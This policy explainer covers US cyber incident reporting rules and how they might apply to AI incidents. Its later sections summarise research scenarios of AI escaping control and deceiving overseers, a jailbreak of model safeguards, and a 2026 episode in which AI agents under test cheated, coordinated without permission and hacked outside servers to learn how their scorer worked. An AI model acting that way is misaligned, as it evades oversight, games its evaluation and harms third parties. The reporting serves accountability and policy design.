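CISA published its proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, in the Federal Register on April 4, 2024. Under the proposal, an incident would be substantial if it led to any of four results.

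| Result | Examples that would probably qualify |
|---|---|
| Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | An attack encrypts a core business system; an intruder has lasting access to the network |
| Serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operations | An attack makes a chemical release at a water plant more likely, or disrupts 911 calls |
| Disruption of business or industrial operations | Ransomware locks a company out of its industrial controls; a hospital cannot operate because its records supplier is under attack |
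| Unauthorized access through a supplier | An intruder gets in through a tampered software update, even if no data is known to be missing |

Congress put the core of these tests in the law as a minimum, so CISA can raise the threshold but not lower it.

The proposal has no numerical cutoffs. Whether a loss is "substantial" depends on factors such as the type and amount of data and how long the problem lasts. A company would not normally have to report that its public website went down for a few minutes, but an email provider might, because its website is its product.

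The supplier test is stricter on companies than the others because it requires no particular degree of harm. CISA designed it this way because of SolarWinds, where a break-in could look minor to each customer and still be part of a national campaign. The test is CIRCIA's closest equivalent to PPD-41's clause on related incidents, and it works better because a company can apply it without knowing about other victims.

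Under all four tests, the result must already have occurred. CISA acknowledged that there were good arguments for requiring reports of potential harm as well, but concluded that the law's wording ruled this out. Its examples of incidents that would probably not qualify include:

- malicious software that an antivirus program isolates before it can run;
- a stolen password that the thief cannot use because the system also demands a second proof of identity;
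- a short outage of a business system;
- an intrusion through a known flaw that the company detects and stops before much else happens.

Congress told CISA to consider how sophisticated or novel an attacker's methods were. CISA did so and decided that this should not affect whether a company must report an incident, since other companies need a warning about any method that works. It also declined to limit reporting to attacks on "critical" systems. Both decisions make the tests easier to apply in the first few days, when a victim often knows what has stopped working but not how the attacker got in.

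### What companies would not have to report

A cyber incident under CIRCIA must involve jeopardy "without lawful authority". The proposal also excludes three kinds of event, even if they pass one of the four tests.

Companies would not have to report lawful government activity, such as a search under a warrant. They also would not have to report an incident that someone causes in good faith while doing what the system's owner or operator specifically asked. This exclusion would cover specialists who accidentally crash a company's network while testing it with an attack the company hired them to make, and a contractor who sets up a device incorrectly. It would not cover a company that shuts down its own network to contain an attack, because the shutdown would not have happened without the attacker.

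The last exclusion is for extortion in which someone threatens to disrupt a system but never does. A company that pays the extortionist must still report the payment.

### When the clocks start

A covered entity must report a substantial incident within 72 hours of when it "reasonably believes" one has occurred, so the 72 hours do not start while an intrusion goes unnoticed. The law forbids CISA to set a shorter deadline. The entity must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it, even if the attack was not substantial.

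A company must report an incident even if it does not know the cause, as long as it reasonably believes that someone may have acted without lawful authority. It need not report if it is certain that nobody did. After reporting, it must send updates whenever it learns something substantially new, until it tells CISA that the incident is over.

### Who would have to report, and how CISA could make them

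The law required CISA to choose covered entities based on the consequences of an attack on them, how likely they are to be targeted, and how far an attack on them would help disrupt critical infrastructure. *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) summarizes the two-part definition CISA proposed. An organization in one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors would be covered if it is larger than a small business under federal rules or if it meets criteria specific to its sector.

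CISA estimated that the rule would cover 316,244 organizations, which would file 210,525 reports by the end of 2033, or about two for every three organizations. It put the total cost at $2.6 billion from 2023, when its own spending on the program began, through 2033. Industry would pay $1.4 billion and the government the rest. Industry's share averages about $4,400 per organization over the whole period. Its largest part is the cost of reading and understanding the rule.

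If CISA has reason to believe a covered entity has failed to report an incident, CISA can ask it for information. If the entity doesn't answer adequately within 72 hours, CISA's director can issue a subpoena. The Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish refusal as contempt. State and local governments are exempt from these measures.

Companies also have an incentive to report on time. Regulators generally cannot use information against a company if they got it only through the company's report to CISA. But if CISA has to use a subpoena, it can pass evidence of wrongdoing to regulators and prosecutors. These rules do little against a company that hides an attack well, because CISA needs some reason for suspicion before it can request information.

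### One attack under both tests

Suppose a criminal gang encrypts the ordering system of a large food distributor that serves three states. Staff find the ransom note at 9 a.m. on Monday, and no trucks leave the warehouses until Friday. The company pays the ransom at noon on Wednesday.

The attack is substantial because it has encrypted a core system and stopped the company from delivering goods, either of which would be enough. The company must report the attack by 9 a.m. on Thursday and the payment by noon. It can combine the two reports because it paid before the 72 hours were up.

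The attack is almost certainly not significant under PPD-41. Some supermarkets run short for a few days, and other distributors fill most of the gap. The company loses a lot of money, but harm to one company is not on the directive's list of harms. Officials would probably rate the incident at level 1 or 2 of the severity schema.

Now suppose the gang uses the same flaw in the same warehouse software against nine more distributors that week. Each attack looks like the first, and none is significant alone. Under the voluntary system, CISA might hear from only two of the ten companies. With reports from all ten, it could see the pattern, warn every other user of the software and give the Secretary grounds to find the attacks significant as a group.

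The reporting test does not cover everything that PPD-41 covers. A company would not have to report an unexploited flaw, or a supplier's faulty update if the company knew that nobody had acted unlawfully.

### Objections and CISA's replies

Companies objected to the scope of the proposal almost immediately. *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, argued that CISA had filled in the law's blanks "in perhaps the broadest way possible". At public town halls in June 2026, many participants urged CISA to narrow the definition of a covered entity, and many wanted it to drop the size criterion.

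Critics of the size criterion had a point, because a large company is not necessarily an important one, and the law required CISA to consider consequences. But a company can check its size in advance, whereas it might argue for weeks about how important it is to the country. CISA did not commit to any change. According to Fein and colleagues, officials at the meetings repeatedly asked critics for specific wording and objective criteria.

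Several participants also warned that the four tests would bring CISA too many reports of little value. CISA had already responded to this concern in 2024, saying the tests were strict enough to exclude routine incidents. If companies had started reporting in October 2025, when the final rule was due, CISA's estimate would work out to more than 25,000 reports a year, or about 70 a day. The true figure could be higher, because CISA encourages companies to report when in doubt.

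Only a handful of these reports are likely to describe significant incidents, given that only three Cyber UCGs are publicly known in ten years. But the rule is partly meant to collect reports that seem low-value, since the attack on the first food distributor would have looked like one of them. The more serious worry is that no one may have time to read them. The White House has proposed cutting CISA's staff by about a quarter, just as the rule would give the agency its largest new stream of information.

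The strongest complaint is about duplication. When CISA published its proposal, more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents already existed, and every state had a data breach law. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, points out that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. Representatives of three sectors told GAO that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder (Geller 2026, *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*).

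Under an exception Congress wrote into CIRCIA, a company need not report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule. But the exception applies only where CISA has an agreement with the other agency, and CISA did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify in its 2024 proposal. At the town halls, CISA promised to coordinate with other agencies but not to loosen the standard for similarity. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was more encouraging in September, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into making the rule fit existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

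Participants also objected to how much they would have to tell CISA within 72 hours. Officials replied that companies could report what they knew and send the rest later. Some participants feared that CISA's collection of sensitive details about companies' defenses and unfixed weaknesses would itself be an attractive target. CISA seemed more open to compromise on this and invited suggestions for shortening the list of required information.

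### A rule that is still not in force

CIRCIA gave CISA 18 months from the proposal to issue a final rule, which put the deadline in October 2025. CISA missed that deadline, and in July 2026 it was aiming for September, after further delays that SC Media linked partly to a DHS shutdown.

The rule went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. As of early December, no decision appears to be public. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, so this one could last until the end of December. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the review gave companies a last chance to make their case to officials.

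Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. On November 9, CISA introduced a more detailed form for anyone who reports, with questions about the type of attack and what the attacker did. The agency hopes better data will help it connect incidents that look unrelated. It did not say whether companies would use the same form under CIRCIA.

The final text is not public, so the 2024 proposal remains the best guide to it. Fein and colleagues, who advise companies on such rules, expect the requirements to stay much the same.

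### Would AI developers be covered?

CIRCIA does not mention AI developers, and AI is not one of the 16 sectors. A company that builds AI models would fit best in the information technology sector. If CISA accepts that, the size criterion would cover any large developer. A start-up with a few dozen employees could fall outside the rule, however powerful its model, unless it met one of the sector-specific criteria.

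If CISA drops the size criterion, as many companies want, even the largest developers would be covered only if they met the criteria for their sector. CISA would have good reason to write those criteria so that they include these developers. The law requires CISA to consider whether access to an organization's "penetration testing tools or techniques", or to its knowledge of security flaws, would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure. Congress was presumably thinking of security companies, but the description also fits a developer whose models can find and exploit flaws in software.

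A developer that is a covered entity would still not have to report everything its models do. The following table applies the 2024 proposal and assumes that the developer is covered.

| Event | Would the developer have to report? |
|---|---|
| Hackers steal a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned | Yes, very probably |
| During a test, the developer's AI agent breaks into another company's network | Probably not, unless the developer's own systems also suffer |
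| A customer's AI agent deletes the customer's records | No, though the customer might |
| A chatbot helps someone make a poison | No |
| Tests show that a model could attack power grids | No |

The theft is easy to classify because it is an ordinary data breach with an unusual target. CISA's list of incidents that would probably qualify includes taking sensitive data without authorization.

The proposal gives an unsatisfactory result in the runaway test, which is the harder case. It requires the organization that suffers the impact to report, so the duty would fall on the company whose network the agent entered, if that company is covered. That company may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The developer has the records of what the agent did, but it would have to report to CISA only if the incident also substantially harmed its own systems or business.

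Even then, the exclusion for good-faith work might apply. CISA would exempt an authorized security test that accidentally damages the systems of the company that requested it, and any resulting effects on that company's customers. A developer that had told an agent to probe the developer's own network could argue that the agent was conducting such a test. The argument would fail for the other company's network, because that company had not requested a test.

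If a customer's agent deletes the customer's own records, the customer's duty to report depends on whether the agent acted "without lawful authority". The customer gave the agent its password and permission to work on the system, but not permission to destroy the data. The proposal does not settle whether the agent is more like a careless contractor, whose mistakes companies do not have to report, or an employee who abuses legitimate access. Under the proposal, a customer that finds its records gone and suspects a hacker must report within 72 hours, but one that already knows its own agent deleted them may not have to report at all.

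A reportable incident must jeopardize a computer system or the information on it. It does not have to involve unauthorized access, so an attack that floods a website with traffic can qualify. When a chatbot helps a poisoner, it is technically working as its developer built it to, and no system is in danger. The test that mentions safety does not change this, because it applies only when a cyber incident has caused the danger. The developer would therefore have nothing to report under CIRCIA, even if the poisoner had thousands of victims.

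CIRCIA would not require a developer to report the dangerous test result either, in this case because no incident has occurred yet. Such a result is arguably the most valuable thing a developer could tell the government, because there would still be time to prepare.

CISA could better address the runaway agent case by clarifying what counts as lawful authority. Congress would have to change the law to require reports about the chatbot or the test result, because the law limits compulsory reports to cyber incidents and ransom payments. The law's protections for voluntary reports have the same limit, so a developer that chose to warn CISA about a poisoning could not rely on them.

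## 2024 and 2025: first plans to extend cyber response to AI

PPD-41 and CIRCIA apply only when a computer system is in danger. In 2024 and 2025, officials and researchers began planning for emergencies involving AI. Officials mostly tried to add AI to existing cyber procedures. Researchers were more willing to propose new bodies, and one of them proposed a new legal test for what AI developers must report.

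### Two exercises and a voluntary playbook

In June 2024, CISA held its first tabletop exercise on AI, where participants talked through an invented incident. The FBI, the NSA and ODNI took part, along with Microsoft, OpenAI and the data company Palantir, while officials from four allied countries observed. Egan, Michaels and Withers describe the exercise in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CISA held a second exercise in September 2024. The aim was to look beyond conventional cyber incidents and work out how companies and agencies could cooperate on AI security, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

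CISA used the lessons in its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, published in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies that develop, supply or use AI can voluntarily share information about incidents. CISA promised to update it regularly.

The playbook's definition of an "AI cybersecurity incident" closely follows the 2014 law on federal information security. An incident must actually or imminently jeopardize, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of another system that the AI system enables or created, or of the information on them. Stealing a model's weights clearly qualifies, as does tampering with a model so that it misbehaves. But if an AI agent broke into a hospital that used no AI, the break-in would be an ordinary cyber incident and arguably not an AI one, because it would endanger the hospital's computers rather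 than the AI system. A chatbot that helps a poisoner falls outside both this definition and CIRCIA's.

The definition has no threshold of harm, and nothing happens automatically when an incident meets it. A company may report the incident to CISA, and CISA may warn others. Egan and colleagues considered the definition a starting point and wanted a broader one that would also cover attackers' use of AI, and failures or misuse of AI systems that put infrastructure or national security at risk.

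### What the AI Action Plan asked for

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan*, which is mostly about helping the American AI industry grow. Its contents are "nonbinding policy goals", in the words of McDermott Will & Emery's *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, so an agency that neglects one breaks no law. Several of the goals concern incident response:

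- CISA should add AI to its response playbooks for federal agencies and have agencies' security chiefs coordinate with their AI and privacy officials and with CAISI, as R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* explains.
- CAISI should work with AI and security companies to get AI into the standards, methods and equipment of incident response teams. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", which teams take to a victim's site, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
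- DHS, CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director should set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC).
- DHS should advise companies on fixing weaknesses in AI systems.

CISA's playbooks for federal agencies give civilian agencies procedures for handling incidents and vulnerabilities, and are separate from its January 2025 playbook for companies. CISA wrote them under the 2021 order that created the Cyber Safety Review Board, according to its *New Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks*. They define a major incident in PPD-41's words, as one "likely to result in demonstrable harm" to the same national interests. Adding AI to them would therefore be a fairly direct way to apply PPD-41's test to AI incidents, at least inside the federal government, without rewriting the directive.

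But the incident procedures apply to confirmed or suspected malicious cyber activity. They would not cover a disastrous mistake by an agency's own AI system with no attacker involved, unless CISA widened their scope. As of December 2026, no AI version of these playbooks appears to be public.

The AI-ISAC has also made slow progress. An ISAC is an organization that companies use to warn each other and the government about threats. Cybersecurity Dive reported that existing ISACs each serve a sector and that this would be the first to serve a technology. Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the idea because he and his colleagues had already urged the government to develop a "nervous system" for AI threats.

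IT-ISAC, which serves information technology companies, argued that no new center was needed, because AI is one of many tools that attackers use and there is no separate ISAC for phishing. This is a good argument where hackers merely use AI to write more convincing emails, but it is weaker for flaws in the models themselves, because a hospital, a bank and a power company may all depend on the same model while belonging to three different ISACs.

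Egan and colleagues wanted AI developers to be members, since they would probably be among the first to notice an AI incident but often have little experience with infrastructure or government. They also warned about the 2015 information-sharing law, which shielded information that companies gave DHS from public disclosure and from regulators. The law lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress had not renewed it by November 1.

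In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said the center was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). A draft memo was circulating among agencies, and Andersen could not say when the work would end. CyberScoop reported that he wanted to avoid a government body that ran parallel to industry efforts.

The White House has since pursued a similar goal by different means. A June 2026 executive order called for a clearinghouse that mirrors the AI-ISAC proposal, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO starts the next phase of AI cybersecurity policy*. In July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and essential service providers would share information about vulnerabilities (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*,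 2026). The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened.

Neither the playbook update nor the new center appears to be complete. The exercises and the playbook for companies were completed before the Action Plan. None of these measures specifies a point at which federal officials must act.

### Red lines and an emergency unit

Researchers had already begun to consider when the government should act. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users get around a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, it considers how the federal government would find out, what it could do and where it would fall short.

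In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses a new model to do much of its AI research, making that research about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the model can find new flaws in the software that confines it and will soon be able to deceive the scientists overseeing it. The company continues because it fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead. Some employees see a threat to national security but don't know whom to tell. Lisa Monaco had presented PPD-41 as the answer to almost the same question from victims of cyberattacks.

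At first, nobody in this scenario has attacked anything, and few people outside the company know about the problem. Officials might use PPD-41's vulnerability clause to treat the flaws in the software confining the AI as a cyber incident, but only if they knew about the flaws. Many of Wasil and colleagues' ten recommendations therefore aim to get officials information. Officials would regularly interview employees at AI developers, staff a hotline with people trained to recognize AI emergencies, and place auditors inside companies, much as nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants.

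A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate with other departments and alert national security advisers in an emergency, but none of these duties would let it order a company to stop. Its coordinating role would resemble that of a Cyber UCG.

Wasil and colleagues also wanted the government to write and rehearse response plans for particular scenarios. These plans might include "red-lines" or "triggers" for activating them. The recommendation does not specify any, and the scenario shows how hard it would be to choose them. Even a numerical trigger, such as a tenfold acceleration in research, would depend on the company's own measurements. A trigger based on deception might never be activated, because the evaluators in the scenario doubt that they could tell if the model was lying.

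### Reporting a broken safety claim

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a more definite trigger. Ortega, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, would require a developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models). The case would use test results to argue that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. After release, "any event which weakens a claim" in the case would count as an incident.

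Suppose a developer has claimed that its model cannot help people without security expertise intercept communications at critical infrastructure, but then finds the model guiding someone through such an attack on an electrical substation. The developer would have to report this even if the attack never took place, because it contradicts the claim.

The report would be due within 24 hours of discovery, a third of the time CIRCIA would allow. If necessary, a government agency would coordinate companies and other agencies to contain the harm. It could then investigate, with access to the developer's documents and model. It could also order every relevant developer to change its safety and security procedures, including developers that had nothing to do with the incident. Neither PPD-41 nor CIRCIA grants a similar power to order such changes.

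Ortega gives the example of someone using a model to write deceptive emails aimed at electricity grid employees. The developer phones the agency six hours after finding out, and the agency warns the grid's operators before the attack happens. About three weeks later, the agency starts looking for the cause and discovers a new jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get past a model's safeguards. It then orders other developers that have not considered this kind of attack to include it in their national security cases, and requires them all to run new jailbreak tests before releasing models.

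The proposal draws on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, where companies and laboratories must report some events that have hurt nobody. In 2024, a nuclear utility in Connecticut reported that a plant's secondary containment had been inoperable for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. Such rules show that an industry can operate under mandatory reporting of near misses. But the nuclear regulator can list the equipment whose failure matters, while AI developers would write many of the claims used to judge their own incidents.

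Ortega's main argument for the approach is that it gives staff a clearer rule. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines a serious AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" harms such as deaths or serious disruption of infrastructure. If a developer learned that its model was about to strengthen an attack on a water treatment plant, its response team might not know enough about water systems to judge whether such harm was plausible. With a national security case, the developer would already have done much of that thinking. The same argument applies to the word "likely" in PPD-41.

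Ortega acknowledges that developers could reduce their reporting duties by claiming as little as possible. The agency could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This would close the loophole but bring back much of the vagueness that the proposal is meant to remove. Employees would have to decide whether an event weakens a claim about "unacceptable" risk, which is not much easier than deciding what is plausible.

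Ortega also does not specify how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim, and limits the proposal to publicly released models. The proposal would therefore not cover Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, in which the dangerous model is still inside the company, unless the government extended the same duties to internal use. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write cases for models at that stage.

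### A standing group like the Cyber Response Group

Egan and colleagues come closest to using PPD-41's arrangements as a model. They admire the CRG because it meets regularly, receives updates from the federal cyber centers, settles disagreements before they become emergencies, and can set up a Cyber UCG when necessary. They write that an AI body "could adopt similar structures".

They propose an AI and National Security Group, which the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would convene. CAISI would supply technical expertise, which they estimate would require about 100 employees and $59.2 million. The group would prepare plans that list, for each kind of AI risk, the government's existing legal powers and the decision-makers to inform. They cite the *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, which went eight years without a substantive revision,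 as a warning against letting such plans go out of date.

The group would report to Congress every quarter, and Congress could specify triggers for more detailed reports. PPD-41 has no comparable duty to keep Congress informed.

Egan and colleagues borrow the cyber system's committee but not its test for when to form a response group, and they propose no other threshold at which their group would have to act. They leave the definition of an AI incident to CISA's updated playbooks, which do not appear to exist yet.

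PPD-41 itself gets little attention in these proposals. Egan and colleagues describe the CRG and the Cyber UCG in a single paragraph, which does not mention that the UCG cannot give companies orders or that its use has been uneven. Ortega does not mention the directive, although an attack on the electricity grid is the sort of incident Obama wrote it for. Ten years of experience with a harm threshold would have been useful evidence for anyone designing another.

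Egan and colleagues examine the Cyber Safety Review Board more critically. They report that companies became reluctant to share information during its review of Salt Typhoon, and that the Board could not compel them to. Its members also worked only part-time. Egan and colleagues propose an AI Security Review Board with subpoena power, full-time members from government and industry, and published criteria for choosing which incidents to review. Companies that cooperated would get some protection from liability.

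They do not expect a new board to replace the rest of the response system. The board would investigate incidents afterward, and one reason they give for needing it is that nobody may know at first whether AI caused a cyber or biological incident. That uncertainty is a problem for any trigger that applies only to AI. PPD-41 avoids the problem by testing for harm, so officials can form a group without knowing the cause.

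### Comparing the triggers

CIRCIA's reporting test depends on harm that has already happened, at least to the victim's own systems, while PPD-41's test depends on likely harm. Ortega would use broken safety claims as the test. Wasil and colleagues' red lines could be set at dangerous capabilities, so they would take effect before anyone has misused a model.

| Trigger | What it catches early | False alarms it invites |
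|---|---|---|
| Harm that has happened | Little, except when one victim's report warns others | Small incidents that never spread |
| Likely harm | Attacks in preparation or under way | Threats that officials overestimate |
| Broken safety claim | Failed safeguards and unexpected misuse | Minor failures that contradict an ambitious claim |
| Dangerous capability | Models that could do serious harm if misused | Models that do well on tests but add little danger in practice |

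Suppose a company tests a new model in February and finds that, without safeguards, it could help an untrained person make a poison. The company adds safeguards, claims they prevent this, and releases the model in March. On April 2, a hobbyist posts a jailbreak that defeats them. On May 10, the company discovers that a customer has used the jailbreak to plan a mass poisoning and already bought the ingredients. On May 20, people start falling ill.

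PPD-41 would not apply because no computer system is in danger, but a government could write similar tests for AI. A capability trigger would be met in February, a broken-claim trigger on April 2, a test of likely harm by May 10 at the latest, and a test of actual harm on May 20.

Officials would have almost seven weeks' warning from the broken claim. But if hobbyists posted 30 other jailbreaks that spring, and each weakened the same claim, the agency would receive 31 reports with no obvious way to tell which one mattered. Officials would have even more time after the February result but would learn less from it, since many models might have the same ability without anyone using them to poison people. By May 10, they would know about a specific customer and his plan, but they would have only ten days to stop him, and none if the company had failed to notice what he was doing.

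The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what each one triggers. Thirty unnecessary reports are a nuisance if an analyst reads them and makes a few phone calls. They are a much greater burden if each leads to an investigation and new rules for the whole industry, although Ortega would let the agency decide which incidents to pursue. As with CIRCIA and PPD-41, the threshold for reporting could be lower than the one for coordination. Developers would have to report broken safety claims, but officials would form a response group only if harm was likely.

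## 2026: AI incidents meet the cyber response system

Between April and December 2026, federal officials responded several times to AI models that could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. They used export controls, an executive order, a clearinghouse for software flaws and a White House task force. No Cyber UCG appears to be publicly known for any of these events, although one plainly fits PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident and another probably does.

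### April to July: a restricted model and an executive order

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it held back from the public because of its hacking abilities. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, so that they could find flaws in their software before attackers did (IAPP, *New AI model sparks alarm as governments brace for AI-driven cyberattacks*).

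Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that by late April the NSA and CAISI had access to the model but CISA did not. That was odd by PPD-41's standards, since CISA leads the work of protecting victims and the NSA leads none of the three lines of effort. The White House was also meeting with companies. Jake Braun, a former deputy cyber director there, told Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that "engagement for engagement's sake is usually a huge waste of time" and that turning those talks into policy would take agencies like CISA.

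PPD-41 was of little use at this stage because releasing a model is not an event that endangers a network. Officials could have treated the flaws that Mythos found as cyber incidents under the vulnerability clause, but not the model's ability to find them.

They had some warning that such a model was coming. Testifying in June for the industry group Frontier Model Forum, Meserole (2026) told a House panel that the newest models' abilities were in line with long-term trends. The research group Epoch AI partly disagreed in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), finding a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of trend. Even by that estimate, a model this capable would have arrived on trend by the end of the year.

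On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its main provisions are:

- The Treasury, with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, must form a clearinghouse within 30 days, where AI companies and infrastructure operators can voluntarily coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
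- CISA must issue directives to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems, and help local governments and small operators such as rural hospitals get security tools.
- Agencies must develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
- Developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.
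- The Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The threshold for a covered frontier model is the kind of capability trigger that researchers had discussed in 2024. The order also makes the director of the NSA responsible for applying it, whereas PPD-41 names no official to decide whether an incident is significant. But the designation has few consequences, because developers take part voluntarily and the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

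The order mentions neither PPD-41 nor the Cyber UCG, which is understandable because it is about preventing attacks. But this means the government's main AI security order of the year did not address who would coordinate the response if prevention failed.

That same month, after receiving reports of a jailbreak affecting the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, the administration used export controls to block the distribution of that model and Mythos 5, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). It also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could offer assurances about its safeguards. Officials could block the models because Congress had passed export control laws, whereas a coordination group has no such power. The trigger resembled the one Ortega had proposed in 2025, a safety claim that turns out to be wrong, but the government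 had no published rule for when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how such steps affect companies' compliance with the wider policy. Developers may well be slower to report problems if they expect the government to block their models.

In mid-July, about two weeks after the deadline, the White House announced that it had set up the clearinghouse as a coordination group of AI developers and essential service providers. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the group included developers of open-source models but did not name any. Unlike a Cyber UCG, the group is permanent, deals mainly with flaws and can work without a finding of significance. It shares a Cyber UCG's weakness of having no clear budget,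 and the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in fiscal 2027.

### July: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On July 11, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began breaking into Hugging Face's servers without any human directing them to.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than in its public products. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages on a board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

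METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent two staff members and a researcher from another organization to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The three visitors did not look into the company's response, so the best source on it is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which is fairly frank about the warnings the company missed.

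| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service, but the people in charge do not grasp what the agents have been doing |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops the intrusion within days |
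| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate; agents gain administrator access to one of its own research clusters |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and collected credentials. In its first disclosure and later updates, OpenAI (2026) called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident" and reported that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

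Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by July 16. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice its agents' activity until after the FBI had heard about the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI's own dates are consistent with this account. The FBI could therefore start the threat response before OpenAI knew it was responsible.

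There appears to be no public record of whether CISA helped Hugging Face, the victim. When the company's staff tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the models could not distinguish a defender's questions from an attacker's. The company instead used a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. A federal agency might have solved this problem by having an official vouch for Hugging Face to American AI companies.

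On July 31, the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing, concerned that it had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". In September, ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reported that senators from both parties had sent their own questions.

### October and November: a task force without CISA

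On October 4, Trump announced a task force on AI's security risks, which he called the "Super Intelligence Force". It was to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A few days earlier, Cairncross had urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents working in critical infrastructure, according to *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026).

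CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without the agency the new group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. Their concern is reasonable, because CISA already runs the government's main partnerships with those companies. CISA may still have had a role in private, but companies may not know whom to call if the agency they usually contact during an attack is not visibly part of the planning. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA was separately making its own preparations, and in November gave its staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

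The task force met on November 12 to discuss how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks. Emil Michael, its vice chair and the Defense Department's technology chief, described progress on national standards for how AI developers would report safety incidents. Members also discussed letting infrastructure companies disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, the subject had become urgent because OpenAI and other developers had disclosed a series of similar breakouts since the summer, often weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

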